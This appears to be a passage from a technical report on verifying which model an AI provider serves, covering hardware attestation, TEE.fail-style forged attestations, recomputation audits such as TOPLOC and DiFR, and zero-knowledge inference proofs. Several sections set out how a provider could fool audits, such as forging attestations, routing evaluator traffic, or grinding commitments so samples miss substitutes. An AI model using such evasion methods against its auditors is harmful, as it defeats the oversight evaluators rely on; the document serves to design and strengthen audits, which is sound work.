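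Most trials so far have covered the test itself rather than the service the public uses. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. Its partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, were to test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks that Google could not see. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial, involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, that used only public material, including the small, old model GPT-2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also agreed to work with OpenMined on such methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

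The Flash Lite result would apply to the model Google's customers use only if the servers answering those customers attested to the same weights.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a service introduced in 2024 that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the user's device checks each server's attestation before sending anything, and encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log. A server running unlisted software therefore can't read or answer the request.

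Apple publishes the software itself so that researchers can examine what the listed releases do. It gives itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to do this, so outsiders may at first have a measurement without the matching software. Apple's staff cannot log in to the servers remotely, and nobody can load extra code onto a running server.

The most useful feature for an evaluator would be that every device makes this check on every request. Apple's system would also make it hard for a provider to imitate Volkswagen's cheating by reserving its best servers for known evaluators. An outside company relays the requests and hides the user's internet address, and the software that distributes requests among servers has no access to the prompt or the sender's identity. Apple designed this to stop an attacker from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised server, but it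 would also stop a provider from steering an evaluator's requests to a special one.

Apple built the system to protect privacy, though, and mainly promises to publish software. To report on the model, an evaluator would also need a published hash for each set of weights and the date of every change.

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two added safeguards for hardware that Apple doesn't own. Apple records every Google machine in the system in a ledger that it can add to but not edit. It also requires attestation based on chips from at least two independent makers for components that could leak user data if compromised. Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software that manages the protected machines, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe in *Powering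 the next era of Confidential AI*. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

### What AI companies offer in 2026

Cohere, a language model developer, sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which runs its models in protected virtual machines. Cohere's *Security Model* says customers don't have to trust Cohere, the cloud provider, or the software that distributes requests. Customers can build Cohere's open code themselves and compare the result with the attestation. Some firmware from the chip maker and the cloud provider remains closed. Attestation shows that the version of this firmware is genuine, but outsiders can't inspect what it does. Intel makes the chip and also runs the service that checks the attestation evidence, so customers rely on Intel for both.

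Google's Private AI Compute also uses protected hardware, but its assurances are difficult to verify, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative for ordinary servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have published a design for running AI models on protected hardware. The design aims to keep both the user's data and the model confidential. Such a system could also prove which model answered, but a company can meet both aims without giving customers a hash of the weights.

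### The cost on current GPUs

GPUs have removed most of the overhead that made the Nitro prototype impractical. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports measurements for Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100. With 64 requests at a time, hardware protection reduced throughput by only 3%, although users waited 16% longer for the first token (79 milliseconds instead of 68).

Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested Nvidia's newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, running each model with and without protection on the same machine. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but they also published their unfavourable results.

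| What ran | Output lost to protection | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B on one H100, one request at a time | 15% | *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* |
| Llama 3 8B on one H100, 64 requests at a time | 3% | *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* |
| Qwen3-8B on one B200, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B on one B200, adapted software | Usually about 1% or less | Asad and Grunseid |
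| MiniMax-M2.7 on four B200s, adapted software | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, adapted software | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The large losses come from communication, because the GPU calculates about as fast with protection as without it. Each command from the main processor to the GPU has to cross an encrypted channel, which takes about 12 microseconds longer. If the software sends n commands for each step of generating text, then

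$$\text{extra time per step} \approx n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

In one test, the serving program vLLM sent about 185 commands per step. This added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, so output fell by a third. Bundling the commands in software avoids most of the delay. In the worst results in the table, the GPU also sat idle after each step while the software waited for the new token. The adapted software removed that wait.

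At a 3% loss, a provider with 1,000 GPUs would need about 31 more to serve the same customers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time needed to start a protected machine or produce an attestation. Still, cost is a weak excuse for a large provider that already owns suitable chips. Publishing enough of the serving software for outsiders to check is probably harder.

### The four failures again

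Attestation is best at detecting a changed version of a model. If Meta had attested to both versions of Llama 4 Maverick, Arena could have seen from their hashes that the ranked model was not the released one. Hashes would also distinguish a 4-bit copy from the 16-bit original it is sold as, a difference that most statistical tests have trouble detecting.

A hash of the weights file still doesn't show whether the weights are rounded on loading or steering vectors are added. But the hardware also measures the code that makes these changes, so an outsider could find them if the code is public. Attestation doesn't show that the code works properly. During Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug, for example, the hardware would have measured and signed the faulty software.

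Whether attestation can reveal a hidden prompt depends on where the prompt is added. Instructions added inside the protected area appear in the measured software or in the prompt's hash. An evaluator who encrypts questions directly to the protected software also knows that nobody added anything on the way. But a chat app usually assembles the prompt on its own servers before passing it to the model. If those servers are outside the protected area, the attestation can be correct about the model and still leave the evaluator unaware of part of the input. The outdated code that affected Grok in July 2025 was upstream of the bot, so an attestation of the model's server alone would have been the same with or without that code.

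A router outside the protected area can send a request to any server. If every server signs its answers, the evaluator can count how many came from each model, even when the product has a single name. If only some do, the evaluator's program must reject unsigned answers, or the provider can send requests to the servers that don't sign. An outside router that can't read encrypted requests can't sort them by subject, so a provider that wants to divert questions about biology has to move its router and classifier inside the protected area, where their code becomes part of the measurement. The provider might refuse to publish the classifier's code for fear of helping attackers, but a measurement of the secret code would still show when it changed. That measurement could have helped testers of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, when the model returned with a stricter classifier.

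Attested software can also pass on text from a model that nobody has attested. Phala's *Claude Opus 4.8* page lists Anthropic's model with an Intel attestation and names Phala as the provider. Nothing on the page indicates that Claude's weights are inside the protected machine. Since Anthropic doesn't publish them, the attestation more likely covers Phala's own software, which forwards the request. It could still be evidence that Phala didn't read or change the question. But it would not prove that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answer, and a buyer who sees the model's name beside the word "attestation" could easily think it would.

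The same gap can let a person do work attributed to the AI. If a server's published code runs only the model and accepts no other input, nobody can type a reply inside it, and anyone who edits the reply afterwards invalidates the signature. Many products do not meet these conditions. Suppose Nate had run its shopping app on protected hardware and the app had sent each order to a "purchasing service". The hardware could have correctly attested that the app sent the order and received a confirmation, while a contractor in the Philippines filled in the form. To rule this out, an evaluator has to find every point at which the attested software takes in text from outside and find out who or what supplies it.

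### When the operator attacks its own machine

An evaluator who relies on attestation has to trust the chip maker to design the protection properly and guard the keys it depends on. This trust is often reasonable, because a chip maker such as Intel gains little from helping a reseller pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. The more pressing problem is that the company being tested may have the machine in its own building.

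In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, following Battering RAM and WireTap earlier that year. All three require physical access to the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that hobbyists could carry out their attack with less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. They extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them forge attestations for unprotected software. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of their forgeries contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

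Nvidia's protection failed with it. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, then passed the check while running a language-model service without protection. A dishonest host could pass the same way while running a cheap model.

In its announcement about *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD, whose processors were also affected, took the same position and planned no firmware updates. This position makes sense for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts the company to guard them, but it is much less useful to an evaluator, who may suspect the party guarding the building. *PAL*M* (2026), a system that uses protected hardware to attest to properties of large models, also leaves physical attacks out of scope.

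Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described how to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. Evaluators can respond by refusing attestations from that generation of chips, but only after someone has published the flaw.

A software update can't repair the weakness behind TEE.fail, because the flaw is in how the processor encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an older Intel design for consumer computers resisted such attacks, but that Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The paper argues that waiting for new hardware is unrealistic and proposes that organisations endorse particular machines in the meantime. In a related approach, *Proof of Cloud* (2025) provides evidence that a protected machine is in a known data centre. Users can also keep a list of individual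 processors they know to be in secure places and reject all others.

How much these fixes help depends on who is being evaluated. An anonymous reseller with a server in a spare room would fail a location check, and without such a check its attestation proves very little. A developer that rents machines from an independent cloud company would need that company's help to tamper with them. But a location check does little against a developer that runs its models in its own data centres, as Google does. Apple's requirement for chips from two independent makers is more useful in that case, because forging one maker's signature would not be enough. An evaluator could also ask for an outside inspector to be present when the machines are installed. Apple already has an independent observer monitor the checks on its servers before they enter service.

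## Recomputing answers and proving them cryptographically

An evaluator who doesn't trust the provider's hardware can check the calculation instead. The provider commits to its weights by publishing their hash. It logs every request with its answer and settings, then publishes a hash of the log. An auditor who holds the same weights reruns a random sample of the logged requests and compares the new answers with the logged ones.

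Rerunning an answer takes less computing time than producing it. A model normally generates one token at a time, but the auditor already has the finished text and can feed it in all at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a three- to fivefold gain in throughput.

Anyone can recompute an open model's answers. For a closed model, the developer has to entrust the weights to someone else, such as a government institute, or load them into protected hardware that runs the auditor's program.

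### Why an honest rerun can differ

Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

A server may change the order when it handles a different number of requests together (a batch) or uses different processors or software. The effect is tiny unless two tokens are nearly tied, in which case it can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with random sampling off, produced 80 different answers.

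Thinking Machines traced most of this variation to batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company made the main calculations batch-invariant, meaning that they add numbers in the same order however many requests share the machine. The outputs were then identical in 1,000 runs. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, adopted the approach, but *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring batch-invariant calculations could cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%.

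Batch-invariant serving has since become faster. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a version that takes 4% to 17% longer per token than normal serving, while the existing modes take between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's batch-invariant software as having minimal overhead. An auditor with the same processors and software as a provider that uses batch-invariant serving could check for an exact match, but other auditors need a test that allows for rounding differences.

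### TOPLOC: comparing internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the numbers inside the model. For each token, the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces a list of 4,096 numbers. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest and their positions in the list, ignoring the small ones because rounding affects them most.

To save space, the provider stores a polynomial P that passes through all 128 points:

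$$P(\text{position}_j) = \text{value}_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 128$$

The arithmetic is modular, meaning that numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, so each coefficient fits in two bytes. With two more bytes for the limit, the record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 bytes per token for storing the full lists.

The auditor reruns the text, finds the 128 largest values in their own run, and evaluates P at those positions. A computer stores each of these numbers as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The auditor rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ between P's results and their own values, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree. A different model has its largest values at other positions, where P returns meaningless numbers.

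| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model, on various processors and software | At most 28 |
| An added prompt to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| An added prompt to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| An added prompt to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The test made no errors in these trials, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at some of the same measurements, which makes the result slightly less impressive. They also expect small changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect, and found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation.

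A bigger gap is that the stored values show that the model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A host could have a cheaper model write the answer, run the real model over it once, and store the correct values. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the extra pass would cancel out the savings. By their figures, though, a single pass over finished text is several times cheaper than generating it, so the host would still save some money.

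### DiFR: making the random choices repeatable

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the random choice of each token. Software draws its "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In a common method of sampling, the model gives each possible token i a score $\ell_i$, the software adds a random number $g_i$ multiplied by the temperature T, and the highest total wins:

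$$t = \arg\max_i \left(\ell_i + T g_i\right)$$

An auditor with the seed can recreate every $g_i$. If $\hat{t}$ is the token the auditor gets and $t^*$ is the one the provider returned, the mismatch is

$$\delta = \left(\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}\right) - \left(\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}\right)$$

The score for each token is zero if the provider's and auditor's tokens agree, small if they differ because rounding decided between two almost equally likely tokens, and large if the model was unlikely to have chosen the provider's token. The auditor caps extreme scores and averages over many tokens. Honest providers and auditors agreed on more than 98% of tokens, so a dishonest provider has little freedom to change tokens undetected. An ordinary statistical identity test needs no cooperation from the provider, but it has to accept any answer the model might plausibly have given.

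The seed should come from the evaluator. A provider that picks its own can try thousands and keep whichever gives the answer it likes.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does. This version needs far fewer tokens but can't check the sampling.

| Fault | Tokens needed, from the text alone | Tokens needed, with internal values |
|---|---|---|
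| 4-bit weights | About 300 | 2 |
| 8-bit storage of the model's earlier calculations | 1,000–5,000 | About 4–20 |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 | Not detectable |

These figures assume the auditor wants to tell a faulty batch from an honest one nearly every time, but some of them set no strict limit on false alarms. For one of the three models, an auditor who could accept only 1% false alarms would have wanted closer to 1,000 tokens than 300 to detect 4-bit weights. Very small faults, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, were hard to detect in that model when the provider and auditor used different processors.

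Karvonen and colleagues audited five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. They turned random sampling off, so they needed no seeds, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each host. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further off. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A wrong prompt is therefore detectable, but evaluators can't tell it from altered weights by the score alone. A host could also behave well only when sampling is off, so a serious audit needs to test with sampling on, which requires seeds.

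Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug, which a hash or an attestation would have missed, partly motivated the team's work. They simulated a sampling fault that affected 1% of tokens and detected it in every setting they describe, although one required 10,000 tokens and a score that emphasised rare, large mismatches.

### How many answers to recheck

If a provider substitutes a share f of its answers, and an auditor rechecks n at random, the chance of finding at least one substitute is

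$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If the provider substitutes 5% of answers and an evaluator rechecks 60 at random, the chance that at least one of the 60 was substituted is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Reaching the same confidence takes roughly 3/f rechecks, where f is the fraction of answers substituted, so about 300 if the provider substitutes 1%.

The formula assumes that every recheck is correct. If a recheck detects a substitute only half the time, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 1% of honest answers fail, an auditor who makes 60 rechecks has a 45% chance of accusing an honest provider. To keep that chance below 5%, an honest answer must fail less than about once in 1,200 rechecks. When the auditor has only the text, a short answer often has too few tokens to achieve that rate, so Karvonen and colleagues pool many answers. Pooling reveals a persistent fault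 but doesn't show which answers the evaluator should discard.

The auditor also has to sample from the right records. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic first planned for Claude Fable 5 would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, so rechecking 60 answers drawn at random from all traffic would have had a 2% chance of including an affected one. An evaluator testing AI research skills should instead recheck answers from that test.

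Finally, the provider must commit to its records before anyone can predict the sample. Otherwise it can substitute freely and produce honest records only for the sampled answers. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, describe a less obvious loophole. If a program picks a random-looking sample by hashing the provider's commitment, the provider can alter a record, see which sample results, and repeat until the sample misses every substitute. On a small model, one attempt took them 12.5 milliseconds. With 5% of answers substituted and 60 rechecked, a provider would need about 22 attempts, which would take less than a third of a second at that speed.

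Lim and Yong's remedy is to have an outside service accept exactly one commitment per request before the auditor reveals a fresh random number. A provider could still refuse to open an unfavorable record, so the audit needs a rule for refusals, and the safest is to count them as failures.

### Proving an answer without showing the weights

Recomputation fails if the developer won't let anyone else hold the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider convince others that a calculation is correct while keeping some of its numbers secret.

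The provider commits to its weights, as before. It runs the model in whole-number arithmetic, where rounding follows fixed rules, and commits to all the intermediate results. It must then show that each result follows from the previous one.

Checking every step in full would mean redoing the work, so these systems rely on random tests. A classic example is Freivalds' check for multiplying tables of numbers, which is most of what a language model does. Suppose the provider states that multiplying the weights W by the inputs X gives Y. The verifier picks a random row of numbers r and tests whether

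$$rY = (rW)X$$

Computing both sides takes far less work than computing the full product. If Y is wrong anywhere, the two sides agree by chance with a probability of at most 1/p, where p is the prime at which the arithmetic wraps around. Some recent systems use a prime near two billion, so the probability is at most about one in two billion.

In this simple form, the verifier has to know W. A full proof system applies related tests to all the steps at once and checks the results against the commitments instead of the weights. To hide the weights completely, the provider also mixes in random numbers that mask what the tests would otherwise reveal.

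The random choices usually come from hashing the provider's commitments, so anyone can check the proof later. This method was unsafe for picking a sample of 60 answers, but it is safe here because a dishonest provider is much less likely to succeed on any one try. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, calculates a chance of error of about one in 2¹⁰³ for one such system, so the provider gains nothing by retrying.

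### From zkLLM to FlashProve

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives a reported proving time of 803 seconds for zkLLM, an early system from 2024, on a model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check, and its size was only 183 kilobytes.

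Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents a system called FlashProve. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the model at the centre of the Arena dispute. The fullest comparison comes from Solberg, who built a competing system, Sable.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass | 183 kB (7-billion model) | Yes |
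| Lim and Yong (September 2026) | 70 billion, but only 5 of 163 parts proved | 1,259 seconds | 4.6 MB | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 401 billion | 111 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion | 44 tokens a second | 141 MB | No |

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied its method to a larger model than FlashProve's, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, but it used ordinary processors and describes the work as "computationally intensive".

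The speeds also measure different things. FlashProve processes stretches of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only the token that comes next. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. But each proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, and FlashProve is more relevant to the companies that evaluators most need to check.

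Proving still adds a large overhead. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts it at 70 to 95 times, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Providers are unlikely to accept this for all their traffic, but an evaluation is small. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, proofs for 1,000 such requests would cost $64. As with signed records, an evaluator could test anonymously and ask for the proofs afterwards.

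### The model in the proof and the model on sale

Both new systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, which differs slightly from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the 16-bit model on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of Maverick disagreed with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The effect on test scores can be small. Solberg found a difference of at most 1.6 points on the MMLU exam for two Qwen3 models. Still, if a provider proves the whole-number version and sells the original, its proof is for a slightly different model from the one it sells.

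In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to avoid this by proving that the ordinary calculation stayed within rounding tolerance. The scheme also commits the provider to its hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. It saves work by checking a random sample of the calculation, so it guarantees only that violations stay below a set threshold. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take about 6.6 times as many samples. The main demonstration so far took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so it is far from a frontier product.

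### What each method covers

| | Rerunning a sample | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hold the weights | The provider and the auditor | Only the provider |
| Who sees hidden prompts | The auditor | Nobody outside, if the proof covers them |
| Computing cost | Less than the original answer, for each one rechecked | Roughly 40 to 95 times the original calculation |
| What the evaluator must trust | The auditor, and the secrecy of the sample | The mathematics, and the software that checks the proof |

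For an open model, rerunning is the better choice today because it takes little computation and can test the version that customers receive. Proofs make sense for closed models whose developers refuse to share the weights. With either method, a commitment identifies particular weights and not a marketing name, as Lim and Yong point out, so a developer could commit to a weaker model under a better model's name from the start.

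If the auditor reruns the model with the prompt that was supposed to be used, a hidden prompt causes a mismatch. If the provider logs the hidden prompt and the auditor uses it in the rerun, the answers match, but the auditor can read the prompt. A cryptographic proof covers the prompt only if the provider has committed to it.

When a router chooses among several committed models, both methods can show which one wrote an answer, so an evaluator could separate Fable's answers from Opus's. They can show whether the router followed its stated rules only if the check includes the router. An auditor could rerun a router or a safety classifier like any other model. Song's first version leaves out separate classifiers and the models that summarise reasoning, though a provider could commit to each one individually.

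A reply typed by a person would almost never match the tokens the model produces with the evaluator's seed, so DiFR or a proof that covers sampling would expose the substitution. TOPLOC alone would not, because the provider could run the model over the person's text and store the resulting values. Like attestation, all these methods cover nothing beyond the model's text, so they would not reveal a contractor who fills in an order form elsewhere.
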